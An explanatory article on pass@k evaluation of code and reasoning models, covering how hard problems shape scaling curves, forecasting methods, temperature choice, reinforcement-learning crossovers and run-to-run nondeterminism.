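Here b is positive, so it is the exponent in the earlier formula with its sign reversed. Γ is the gamma function, whose value is fixed for any given b. The converse also holds under mild conditions, so a power law in the average requires this kind of density near zero.

A rough version of the argument takes one line. The share of problems with p below 1/k is

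$$\int_0^{1/k}C\,p^{\,b-1}\,dp=\frac{C}{b}\,k^{-b}$$

and these are roughly the problems that remain unsolved. The smaller b is, the more the problems pile up near zero and the slower the progress. With b = 1, ten times as many samples cut the failure rate to a tenth. With b = 0.3, they only halve it.

The case b = 1 is easy to work out exactly. Suppose p is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average failure rate is

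$$\int_0^1(1-p)^k\,dp=\frac{1}{k+1}$$

so pass@k = k/(k + 1). That gives 50% at k = 1, 90.9% at k = 10, 99.0% at k = 100 and 99.9% at k = 1,000. A benchmark on which every problem has p = 0.5 also has a pass@1 of 50%, but its failure rate at k = 10 is 0.1% instead of 9.1%. At k = 100 it is less than one in 10³⁰, compared with one in 101. The whole difference comes from the hard end. On the evenly spread benchmark, 95% of the failures at k = 100 come from the 3% of problems with p below 0.03.

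The mathematics is correct, but it assumes a smooth distribution of p. A real benchmark has a finite number of problems, so there is a smallest p above zero. When k is much larger than 1/p for that smallest value, the failure rate again falls geometrically towards the share of problems with p = 0. A power law can therefore hold only over a limited range of k.

It is less certain why benchmarks contain the concentration of hard problems that this explanation requires. Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that designers deliberately include a range of difficulty and that researchers pay more attention to curves that show a neat pattern, but they test neither idea. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) had already derived a similar curve from a mixture of easy and difficult problems. It also derived one from correlations between repeated trials, but that derivation doesn't apply when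 the samples are independent.

### Forecasting pass@k at large k

If the hardest problems determine the curve at large k, a forecast has to estimate their pass rates accurately, but these are the rates that a small number of samples measures worst. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* compares three ways of forecasting from a limited number of samples.

The most common method plots the logarithm of pass@k against the logarithm of k and extends a straight line to larger k. The line has no upper limit, so it often predicts scores above 100%. The method also breaks the assumptions of ordinary regression, because the estimates at different k all come from the same samples and are far from independent. For a single problem with both passes and failures, the estimate at one k determines all the others. A power law may also hold only at values of k beyond those observed,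 in which case the method fits the line to the wrong part of the curve.

The second method, adapted from Schaeffer and colleagues, estimates p for each problem, sorts the estimates into bins and fits a curve to the bins. It consistently predicted scores that were too low, because the bins put too much weight on values near zero.

The third method assumes that p follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. It fits them directly to the number of passes and attempts on each problem. The forecast is then

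$$\text{pass@}k=1-\frac{B(\alpha,\beta+k)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}$$

where B is the beta function. With α = β = 1 the distribution is even and the formula reduces to k/(k + 1). For large k the failure rate falls as $k^{-\alpha}$, so α does the job of b in the theorem.

This version also divides its samples unevenly among problems. At each step it samples the problem with the fewest passes so far, breaking ties in favor of the one with the fewest attempts. Hard problems get more samples because pass@1,000 is nearly the same for p = 0.25 and p = 0.75 but very different for p = 0.001 and p = 0.01. On CodeContests and MATH, the combined method came closest to reference scores based on 10,000 samples per problem. The experiments on these benchmarks couldn't isolate how much of the improvement came from the uneven sampling. In simulations, it helped most when one or a few problems were much harder than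 the rest.

Sixteen samples per problem can be too few to predict pass@1,000, even with an unlimited supply of similar problems. Singh and Singh showed this using the 10,000-sample records from Brown and colleagues. For Llama-3-70B-Instruct on CodeContests, the 16-sample results would have been compatible with any pass@1,000 from 22.5% to 49.7%, while the full records give about 29%. With 64 samples per problem, the range would have shrunk to almost nothing. The uncertainty comes from problems where the chance p that one sample passes is between about 1/k and 1/n. These problems rarely pass in n samples but often do in k, although the width of the range depends on the entire spread of p.

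They also tested the beta method with 64 samples per problem. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it predicted that Llama-3-70B would fail 0.001% of the time at k = 1,000, but the estimate from the records was about 0.2%. Almost all of that 0.2% came from one problem with p = 0.0013. Every other problem had p above 0.2, and a smooth curve misses an outlier like that. The absolute error is tiny, but the prediction was too low by a factor of about 200, which would matter to anyone who cares about rare failures.

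A beta distribution also puts no problems at exactly p = 0. Like the formula from Brown and colleagues, it assumes that the score would eventually reach 100%, so it can't be used to test whether a ceiling exists. *Efficient Prediction* acknowledges that with 10,000 samples per problem, it can't check forecasts that depend on values of p below about one in 10,000.

### Real and apparent ceilings

The invented benchmark has a true ceiling at 90%, because more samples don't help on problems where p = 0. In a real evaluation, the curve may instead appear to stop rising because the sampling budget ran out. Llama-3-70B failed 87 of the 140 CodeContests problems on all 10,000 samples, so its pass@10,000 was about 38%. Its pass@1,000 was about 29%, and its pass@16 was about 16%. The last tenfold increase in samples added nine points, which suggests the model had not reached its limit.

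Current models show the same pattern on harder work. *CUA-SWE* (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra three attempts at each of 29 game-building tasks. The model solved 11 tasks (37.9%) on its first attempt, 17 (58.6%) within two attempts and 18 (62.1%) within three. The second attempt therefore added six tasks and the third added one. Luck could account for much of that drop, since there were so few tasks and only one sequence of three attempts at each.

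Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, went further, with 32 independent attempts at each of 100 tasks that an agent completes by typing commands into a terminal. They compared GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, with two models small enough to run on a consumer device:

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@32 | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 72.8% | 92.0% | 71% |
| Tmax-9B | 55.1% | 84.0% | 64% |
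| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0% | 85.0% | 74% |

Suvarna and colleagues emphasise that the small models gained more from repeated attempts (28.9 and 43.0 points) than GLM-5.2 did (19.2 points). But GLM-5.2 started at 72.8%, so it could gain at most 27.2 points, and all three models eliminated similar shares of their initial failures. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a harder benchmark, Tmax-9B needed 32 attempts to reach 61.8%, about what GLM-5.2 achieved with one.

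Some ceilings come from the rules of the evaluation. The value of p depends on the time limit, the token limit and the tools as well as on the model. If a task takes more tokens than an attempt may use, every attempt fails and p is 0 under those rules, however capable the model. (A faulty set of tests that rejects every correct program has the same effect.)

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI with much larger token budgets than usual. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of demanding software tasks, raising the limit from about 16 million to 30 million tokens per run added only 0.3 points, so the curve looked flat. But letting a model submit further answers within the same run raised the score by 14.4 points over its first submissions, and 90% of that gain came within three or four submissions.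 These submissions aren't independent samples, because the model had access to its earlier work and in half of the runs was also told whether each answer was correct. But they show that a score can flatten as the token limit grows while further submissions still raise it.

### What can "the model cannot solve it" mean?

Strictly speaking, p is almost never zero. If every token has at least a tiny probability at each step, so does every program that fits within the length limit. Brown and colleagues point out that such a model would solve every problem with unlimited samples. This assumes that the sampling settings don't discard unlikely tokens and that the tests accept at least one program. On this view, no model has a true ceiling below 100%, and Pythia could solve all of CodeContests.

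That is correct but of no practical use. Suppose only one program would pass, it is 100 tokens long, and the model gives each correct token a probability of one half. Then p is about 8 × 10⁻³¹. Drawing a billion samples every second since the beginning of the universe would have given about a 0.03% chance of producing that program. A useful claim about what a model can solve has to exclude successes this unlikely.

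Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) raise a similar objection in *Beyond Pass@k: Breadth-Depth Metrics for Reasoning Boundaries*. As k grows, pass@k approaches the share of problems with p above zero, which can reward luck. In one set of probability exercises, the correct answers took only 30 different values, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved every problem when given 8,192 samples. Random guessing among those values would solve 97% of such problems within 100 tries. Dragoi and colleagues propose setting a minimum success rate and counting only the problems on which the model reaches it. On the invented benchmark, a minimum of 0.01 counts 90% of the problems, and a minimum of 0.2 counts 70%.

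This objection matters more when answers are easy to guess. Brown and colleagues read 105 worked solutions in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct had reached the listed answer to a GSM8K problem, including some from problems it rarely solved, and found the reasoning sound in over 90% of them. So even in mathematics, a rare success is not always luck. Code that has to pass a decent set of tests is much harder to guess than a number. Consistent with this, one of the smallest Pythia models eventually matched the answer on more than half of the MATH problems, while none of the eight Pythia models ever produced a passing program on CodeContests. For code, then, I expect luck to be a smaller problem than the cost of sampling.

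The claim that a model "cannot solve" a problem is most defensible when it includes the number of attempts. If n independent samples all fail, an evaluator can be 95% confident that p is below roughly 3/n. Qwen3.5-9B failed all 32 attempts at one of the terminal tasks in *Blind Spots*, so p could still be as high as 9%. At that rate, 100 attempts would almost certainly produce a success. For the 87 CodeContests problems that Llama-3-70B never solved in 10,000 samples, the limit is about 0.03% each, and a thousand more samples would have at most a one in four chance of solving any given one.

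Further sampling can test such a claim directly. For *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch AI picked ten very hard mathematics problems that GPT-5 had never solved and gave it 100 more attempts at each. It solved none. The value of p for each problem was probably below about 2% after 132 failures, and there was clearly no large group of problems that another hundred attempts would solve.

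Even then, the limit applies to a particular model and set-up. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved a problem in the hardest tier that no model had solved before. It apparently did so by finding a 2011 preprint that shortened the work and that the problem's author hadn't known about. On the terminal task that Qwen3.5-9B failed all 32 times, GLM-5.2 succeeded 26 times.

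## How do temperature and training change the curve?

The shape of a pass@k curve depends on how the success probability p varies across the problems in a benchmark, and each p depends on the model and its settings. Changing the temperature shifts every p without altering the model. Further training alters the model and can raise the average p while lowering it on some problems.

### From token probabilities to programs

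A language model gets its token probabilities by computing a score x for every token and applying the softmax function. The temperature T divides the scores first, as Xu, Alon and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models of Code*, write it: softmax(x/T). Written out, the probability of token i is

$$P(i)=\frac{e^{x_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{x_j/T}}$$

Sampling at temperature T raises each token's original probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20% at T = 1. At T = 0.5, squaring gives 0.64 and 0.04, which become 94% and 6% after rescaling. At T = 2, the probabilities become 67% and 33%. As T approaches zero, the probability of the more likely token approaches 100%.

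A program involves many such choices, so small changes multiply. Take a toy model that makes 20 choices in a row, each between an 80% token and a 20% token. On problem A, the only passing program uses the likelier token every time. On problem B, it needs the less likely token at one particular step and the likelier token at the other 19:

| Temperature | Chance of the likelier token | p on problem A | p on problem B |
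|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 99.9% | 98% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 30% | 1.9% |
| 1 | 80% | 1.2% | 0.3% |

Randomness only hurts performance on problem A. On problem B, the model needs some randomness to choose a less likely option at one step, but too much causes errors at the other 19. The best temperature for B is about 0.47. In real programs, a different choice at one step is less likely to cause failure, since many different programs usually pass the same tests.

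Real models show the same two shapes. In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) tested four open models on LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive programming problems, and on two benchmarks outside programming. They typically drew 1,500 samples per problem at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. On nearly every problem, as temperature increased from zero, p either fell from 1 or rose from 0 to a single peak and then fell. For many fairly easy problems, the peak was just above temperature zero, so a slight increase in temperature was enough to get the model off a wrong greedy answer.

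### Why the best temperature depends on k

Consider a benchmark of two problems. At a low temperature, their success probabilities are 0.95 and 0.001. At a high temperature, they are 0.7 and 0.03. The scores are:

| | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low temperature | 48% | 50% | 55% |
| High temperature | 37% | 63% | 98% |

The high temperature lowers the success rate of a single attempt on the easy problem by 25 percentage points, but by k = 10 the model still solves that problem almost every time. On the hard problem, the high temperature raises the chance of success within 100 samples from 10% to 95%. The low temperature is better for one or two samples, and the high temperature is better for three or more.

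For any single problem, pass@k rises whenever p rises, so the temperature with the highest p is best at every k. This makes the usual explanation for why the best temperature rises with k, that larger k rewards variety among the samples, a little misleading. In the example, the easy problem always does better at the low temperature and the hard one at the high temperature. Jeong (2026), in *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?*, points out that the benchmark's optimum can move only because problems respond differently to temperature. As k grows, differences in the benchmark score come to depend on the hard problems instead of the easy ones.

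Jeong also proves a sufficient condition for the best temperature never to fall as k grows. Broadly, a rise in temperature must increase p by a larger proportion, or reduce it by a smaller one, on problems where p is currently low. (The proof also needs each pass@k score to have a single peak as temperature varies.) This condition doesn't always hold. In one of Jeong's invented examples, a fifth of the problems have p = 0.7 − 0.6t and the rest have p = 0.2 + 0.6t, for temperatures t between 0 and 1. The best temperature is 1 for one sample and 0.72 for three, and it approaches 0.42 as k grows. At t = 1, p is 0.8 for the larger group but only 0.1 for the smaller one. With more samples, lowering the temperature from 1 improves the smaller group's pass@k by enough to outweigh the larger group's loss.

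### One curve from several settings

Chen and colleagues found that, for a Codex model with 679 million parameters, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. They then plotted the best score at each k, whichever temperature produced it. Xu and colleagues later found the same general pattern when they tested PolyCoder, an open model trained on code in 12 programming languages, at temperatures from 0.2 to 0.8. Low temperatures were best for pass@1, middle ones for pass@10 and higher ones for pass@100. But for the largest PolyCoder model, 0.8 was too high even for pass@100.

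A curve built from the best temperature at each k does not describe any single configuration. In the two-problem example, it would start at 48% and reach 98%, though neither temperature gives both scores. At any fixed setting, the gain from each additional sample never increases with k, but on this curve it can. The second sample adds 2.4 points at the low temperature, and the third appears to add 3.0 because the curve switches to the high temperature.

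The GPT-J scores on HumanEval given earlier, 11.6% for pass@1 and 27.7% for pass@100, are each the better of two results, one at temperature 0.2 and one at 0.8. Such figures in published tables show how well a model does with one attempt and with a hundred when the temperature is chosen separately for each. They are a poor basis for working out how p varies across problems, because the two scores may come from different sets of p values.

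### What newer sweeps found

Another option is to mix temperatures within one set of k samples. Orly and colleagues calculated the best possible mixture and found that it beat any one fixed temperature by about 10% at some values of k, but most of that advantage disappeared against a single temperature chosen to suit k. If two hard problems have different best temperatures, splitting the samples between those temperatures gives each problem only half the attempts at its own best setting. The split therefore helps only if p at that setting is more than twice p at a compromise temperature, which is rarely true for problems of similar difficulty. Problems that are far easier or harder than k samples can handle barely affect the choice, since the model solves them almost always or almost never.

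No single temperature is best for every set-up. *S* (2025), which studies ways of using extra computation for code generation, reports improvements up to a temperature of 0.7, followed by a plateau or decline. *Devstral* (2025) reports a pattern closer to the opposite of Codex's for a coding agent. Pass@1 was around 43% at all four temperatures tested, from 0.1 to 1.0, but 0.1 and 0.4 tended to do better with more attempts. The test stopped at four attempts, so it provides little evidence about large k. An agent also makes many decisions in each attempt, so two attempts may differ considerably even at a low temperature.

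The effect of temperature also depends on top-p, which restricts each choice to the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a given share. *PennyCoder* (2025) tested a model for quantum computing code on 264 problems. The model solved about 43% at temperature zero, 33% at temperature 1 with top-p at 0.5, and only 6% at temperature 1 with top-p at 1.0, which keeps every token. A paper that reports temperature without top-p therefore omits part of the configuration.

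*The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared greedy decoding with the average score of 128 samples at temperature 1.0 and top-p 1.0. On HumanEval, GPT-4-Turbo scored 89.6% with greedy decoding and 84.1% with sampling, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 58.5% and 31.8%. These models are old, but the results show how much single-attempt accuracy a smaller model can lose when sampled at temperature 1.0.

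If greedy decoding is fully deterministic, every sample for a problem is the same program, so p is either 0 or 1 and pass@k equals pass@1 for every k. Llama's greedy score would stay at 58.5% however many samples were drawn. In practice, repeated runs at temperature zero can differ slightly. The flat line comes entirely from the decoding setting and doesn't show what the model could solve with some randomness.

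Some companies that host reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, fix the temperature or give users no control over it. Samples can still vary, so evaluators can measure pass@k, but only at the company's chosen setting. A low score at k = 100 might mean that the model can't solve the remaining problems or that the setting favours good single answers, and outsiders can't check which by raising the temperature. It is also unfair to compare that score with one from an open model whose temperature the evaluator has tuned for k = 100. Evaluators can change the temperature of open-weight reasoning models, and the sweep by Orly and colleagues included one, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B.

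### Reinforcement learning against tests

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check. For code, the model generates a group of samples for each problem, the tests give each sample a reward of 1 or 0, and training makes the successful samples more likely. GRPO, a widely used algorithm for this, gives sample i the score

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

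where r stands for the rewards in the group. If two of eight samples pass, each of them gets a score of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If all eight fail, the rewards are identical and the group gives no signal at all. For a problem with p = 0.01, that happens 92% of the time. Meanwhile, updates from other problems change the same network, and they can easily make this rare solution rarer.

The average reward is the average success probability, so this procedure trains directly for pass@1. Like lowering the temperature, it can raise pass@1 while reducing pass@k at large k. If training changed the two success probabilities in the earlier example from 0.7 and 0.03 to 0.95 and 0.001, pass@1 would rise from 37% to 48%, and pass@100 would fall from 98% to 55%. The trained model's curve would start above the original model's curve and then cross below it.

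Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, looked for such crossovers in mathematics, code and visual reasoning. For code, they compared two trained models, each with the model it was trained from. CodeR1-Zero-Qwen2.5-7B had trained for 832 steps on 12,000 programming problems. They tested it on 279 LiveCodeBench problems and on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add tests to older Python benchmarks. They tested the larger DeepCoder-14B only on LiveCodeBench because of the compute required. They sampled from both models at a temperature of 0.6, and the largest k on each curve was typically 128, 256 or 1,024.

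They report that for code, as for mathematics, the trained models led at small k and the starting models overtook them at large k. They also list which of LiveCodeBench problems 400 to 450 each 7B model solved. The starting model solved 23 and the trained model 20, with 19 in common, so the trained model lost four problems and gained one. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would still occur by chance more than a third of the time, so this list alone is weak evidence of a decline.

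The clearest numbers come from mathematics. Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and tested it on 821 problems that they had kept out of training:

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 steps produced most of the gain in pass@1 and lowered pass@256 by less than a point. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4 points. On another mathematics benchmark, training increased both the number of problems with success rates near 1 and the number with a rate of exactly 0. Repeated attempts gave the same result more often after training, partly because there were more problems that the model failed on every attempt.

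Reduced randomness explains only part of the loss in pass@k after training. On mathematics problems, Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as random as the starting model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but remained below the starting model's at large k, so training had also moved some probability to wrong answers.

They conclude that current RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but doesn't add new ones. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, instead raised pass@k on mathematics at every k.

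### Do lucky answers explain the crossovers?

Critics replied that the starting model's lead at large k might be luck, since it gets many chances to reach a correct number by faulty reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore proposes CoT-Pass@K, which counts a sample only if both its answer and its chain of thought (the written reasoning) are correct.

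Every answer in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 uniform random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues accept that guessing is a problem in mathematics, so they checked the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. On GSM8K, the starting model had at least one properly reasoned solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23. On a filtered set of six AIME problems, the starting model had one for five and the trained model for four. Luck contributed, but these small samples don't suggest that it favoured the starting model much.

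Yue and colleagues found crossovers on code benchmarks too. Luck is a weaker explanation there because correct code is much harder to guess, so luck probably doesn't account for all crossovers.

### How many of the crossovers are real?

A more serious objection is that many of the crossovers could be noise. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) notes that estimates at neighbouring k reuse the same samples, so separate error bars at each k can't establish that two curves cross. Yang requires evidence of both an early lead and a later loss, using confidence bands that hold for all k at once. Of nine public RLVR models tested at the usual token limits, only one met this standard, and only narrowly. None met it after correcting for the number of comparisons.

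Whether the curves crossed depended on the token limit. On 1,000 mathematics problems, the curves for DeepScaleR-1.5B and its starting model did not cross at 8,000 tokens per response. They visibly crossed at 16,000, but only the crossing at 32,000 had statistical support. The starting model writes longer answers, so at the lowest limit it ran out of tokens in 31% of its samples, against 12% for the trained model. Because unfinished answers count as failures, a tight limit can hide a crossover by lowering the starting model's score.

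With the higher limit and 1,060 new competition problems, Yang confirmed crossovers for two 1.5B models at between about 10 and 60 samples. Yang found no supported loss in two 7B models. Yang also trained four versions of another 1.5B model with GRPO and measured them directly up to k = 4,096. All four fell behind the starting model at around k = 200 and stayed behind.

Crossovers do happen, but most hard problems became easier on average after training. The damage was concentrated in the 2–3% of problems that the starting model could solve but on which the trained model kept giving the same wrong answer. For example, the starting model solved two AIME problems in 14 of 128 samples each, while another model, after training, solved one of them 105 times and the other never. These results are for mathematics, and failing programs may not converge on one wrong answer in the same way.

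### Can training solve what the starting model never did?

On code, the best counterexample to Yue and colleagues is *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), which describes a 7B model trained with reinforcement learning in several stages, first on mathematics, then on code. On LiveCodeBench v6, the trained model stayed about 10% ahead of its starting model at every k tested from 1 to 1,024. With 64 attempts per problem, it solved 23 problems on which the starting model failed every time. The estimates are noisy near k = 1,024, the number of samples per problem, but such a steady gap is hard to reconcile with a rule that the starting model always catches up.

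The starting model had already learned from a stronger reasoning model, and training was long, with more than a thousand steps in the first mathematics stage alone. The team also gradually raised the sampling temperature and the number of samples per problem during code training. Any of these might explain why the result differs from that of Yue and colleagues. Longer training alone does not reliably prevent crossovers. ProRL, which prolongs reinforcement learning, improved results on puzzles that its starting model handled badly, but a ProRL model was also one of the two models whose crossovers in mathematics Yang confirmed.

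*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested the question under tighter control. The researchers turned an old factory-building game into a programming language with new syntax that no model could have seen before. Their starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, failed all 100 test problems from one family at pass@128. Ordinary GRPO made no progress because every sample in every group failed. The researchers then gave partial credit for the share of tests passed. This stopped helping after about 100 steps, with well under 1% of samples fully correct, but those few successes gave training something to build on. They switched back to all-or-nothing rewards. The success rate barely changed for roughly 450 steps, then rose abruptly, and the model eventually solved the whole family.

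The starting model failed all of at least 12,800 attempts, which puts its average p below about 0.02%, so the improvement is hard to describe as only a sharpening of existing ability. However, the result covers one narrow family of synthetic problems, and the model trained on 742 others of the same kind. Sun and colleagues say that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens existing skills in easier conditions or weaker set-ups.

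*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026), a theoretical paper, argues that a trade-off between pass@1 and pass@k at larger k is unavoidable. It models training as shifting probability among a fixed set of strategies that all problems share. For example, strategy A might always solve 80% of the problems and never the other 20%, while strategy B does the reverse. A model that picks each strategy half the time has a pass@1 of 50% and a pass@10 of 99.9%. If training makes it pick A 90% of the time, pass@1 rises to 74%, but pass@10 falls to 93%.

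Liu proves that when each strategy is the only way to solve some problems, any gain in pass@1 must lower p on at least one problem. This doesn't always produce a crossover, because the proof of one also requires that the hardest problems depend entirely on strategies with below-average success. If one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem, training can improve pass@1 without lowering p on any problem. Liu's model also doesn't allow training to add a new strategy, so its conclusion that RLVR can't expand the set of problems a language model can solve is partly an assumption. That assumption looks wrong in the experiment by Sun and colleagues.

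### Training for the best of k

If training for pass@1 can sacrifice rare solutions, one remedy is to train for pass@k instead. The effect on each problem follows from the formula. A small change in p changes pass@k by a factor of

$$\frac{d}{dp}\left[1-(1-p)^k\right]=k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

For k = 1, this weight is 1 for every problem. For k = 10, it is 9.1 when p = 0.01, 3.9 when p = 0.1, 0.02 when p = 0.5, and practically zero when p = 0.9. Training for pass@10 therefore gives nearly all the weight to problems that the model seldom solves.

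According to *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026), Tang and colleagues were the first to train for pass@k with reinforcement learning. *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a simple version that divides the samples for a problem into groups of k, rewards each group as a whole, and compares the groups to calculate a score for each sample. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* reports that training for the best of k samples keeps outputs more varied and solves more problems. The 2026 paper extends this work with an estimator whose scores average zero, to make training steadier.

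The same weights also create a risk. If p on an easy problem falls from 0.99 to 0.9, pass@1 drops by nine percentage points, but pass@10 hardly changes. Training only for pass@10 does almost nothing to prevent this. Jeong cites work on this conflict, in which emphasizing hard problems works against pass@1. A developer whose users run a model once should be wary of this trade, but one who can generate ten programs and test them all may find it worthwhile.

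*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) aims to avoid the choice with Per-Problem Base Anchoring, a method that adjusts training according to how often the starting model solves each problem. It trains as usual on problems with enough correct samples, but keeps the model close to its original behaviour on those where successes are too rare to appear reliably in a training group. In a study of 3,000 mathematics problems, models trained with ordinary GRPO stopped solving some problems that the starting model had occasionally solved, while anchoring preserved those rare solutions.

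## Why do repeated evaluations differ, even at temperature zero?

Evaluating the same model twice, on the same problems and with the same settings, rarely gives exactly the same score. Much of the difference is intentional, because sampling above temperature zero is random. Fixing the seed, which is the starting value of the random number generator, makes the generator produce the same numbers each time, and greedy decoding uses no random numbers at all. On most hosted models, neither method makes an evaluation exactly repeatable, even though either one should be enough.

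### From a rounding error to a different program

The differences begin with rounding. Computers usually store fractions as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, so a total can depend on the order in which the numbers are added. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, reports that adding eight numbers with a true sum of zero in 10,000 random orders gave 102 slightly different totals.

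A language model needs billions of additions to produce each token, and it commonly stores the results in a format called BF16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. The additions run in parallel on the many cores of a graphics processor (GPU). Thinking Machines Lab argues that the standard routines for text generation combine their partial sums in a fixed order, contrary to the popular explanation that the order varies because the cores finish at unpredictable times. The same matrix multiplication, repeated a thousand times on a GPU, gave exactly the same result every time.

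The batch, which is the group of requests that a server processes together, does vary. With a large batch, each core can compute whole sums by itself. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the routine may split each sum among several cores and add the pieces at the end, which changes the order of the additions. A server that received the same batch again would give the same outputs, but a user can't control how many other requests arrive at the same moment.

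The resulting differences are tiny and usually harmless, unless two tokens are almost equally likely. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li et al., 2025) shows the token probabilities from two greedy answers to the same question. In one answer, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while in the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The answers therefore differed at that word, and they could diverge further because each later token depends on the text before it.

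Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero. It received 80 different responses, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", which are both correct. In a program, an equally small difference could change just a variable name, or it could lead to a different algorithm.

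### How far do scores move?

Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on LiveCodeBench. They ran four small models with greedy decoding on 12 set-ups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. They did this in BF16 and again in FP32, a format with about seven significant digits. On the problems of medium difficulty, the results were:

| Model | Problems with differing texts, BF16 | Same, FP32 | Standard deviation of score, BF16 | Same, FP32 |
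|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 100% | 20% | 2.3 points | 0.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 100% | 23% | 2.1 points | 0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 89% | 0% | 1.4 points | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 98% | 3% | 0.7 points | 0.4 |

In BF16, the models produced at least two different texts for nearly every problem, but the scores typically moved by only a point or two. Many changes to a program don't affect whether it passes. Those that do can cancel out when one problem goes from fail to pass and another from pass to fail. The two DeepSeek models are reasoning models, and their long working gives them more chances to hit a near-tie. The most striking figure from Yuan and colleagues, a standard deviation of 9 points for one of these models, comes from an AIME competition with 30 problems, where each answer is worth 3.3 points.

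They attribute the changing order of additions to the scheduling of parallel threads, an explanation that Thinking Machines Lab rejects. Their measurements don't depend on which explanation is right, because they changed the hardware and batch size deliberately.

They also suggest that BF16 makes pass@1 harder to reproduce at higher temperatures. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME, the standard deviation of pass@1 across six set-ups was 1.7 points with 16 runs and 0.4 with 64. But sampling noise alone could explain these figures. If p(1 − p) averages 0.1 over 30 problems, the rerun-noise formula gives 1.4 points with 16 runs and 0.7 with 64. With 64 runs, pass@1 also varied more in FP32 than in BF16. When sampling is already random, a rounding error mostly replaces one random sample with another that has practically the same chance of passing.

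Hosted models can vary much more than the table suggests. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) tested five of them at temperature zero with a fixed seed, running each ten times on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. On some sets, a model's best and worst runs differed in accuracy by as much as 15 percentage points. None of the tasks involved writing code.

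TARr@10 is the share of questions for which all ten outputs match character for character, and TARa@10 is the share for which all ten final answers match, whether right or wrong. With worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o gave the same answer all ten times on 99.6% of questions about following directions, but the same text on only 46%. On college mathematics, all ten answers matched for half of the questions, and no question produced the same text all ten times. GPT-4o answered 69% of the mathematics questions correctly in a typical run. At least one of the ten runs was right on 88% of the questions, and all ten were right on 44%.

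The 88% is effectively a pass@10 score. If greedy decoding had been perfectly repeatable, it would have equalled the score of a single run. The models are now old, and some of the variation may come from the hard-coded rules that extracted each answer from the text. But one of the five, Llama-3-8B, gave identical outputs when Atil and colleagues ran it on their own GPUs without the usual speed optimisations. This suggests that hosting caused at least part of the variation, and the title of the published version, *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments* (2025), emphasises hosting too. Longer outputs also tended to agree less, which is a bad sign for code. Bjarnason and colleagues, whose work on agents appears below, cite a study by Ouyang and colleagues in which repeated requests for code gave different programs even with greedy decoding.

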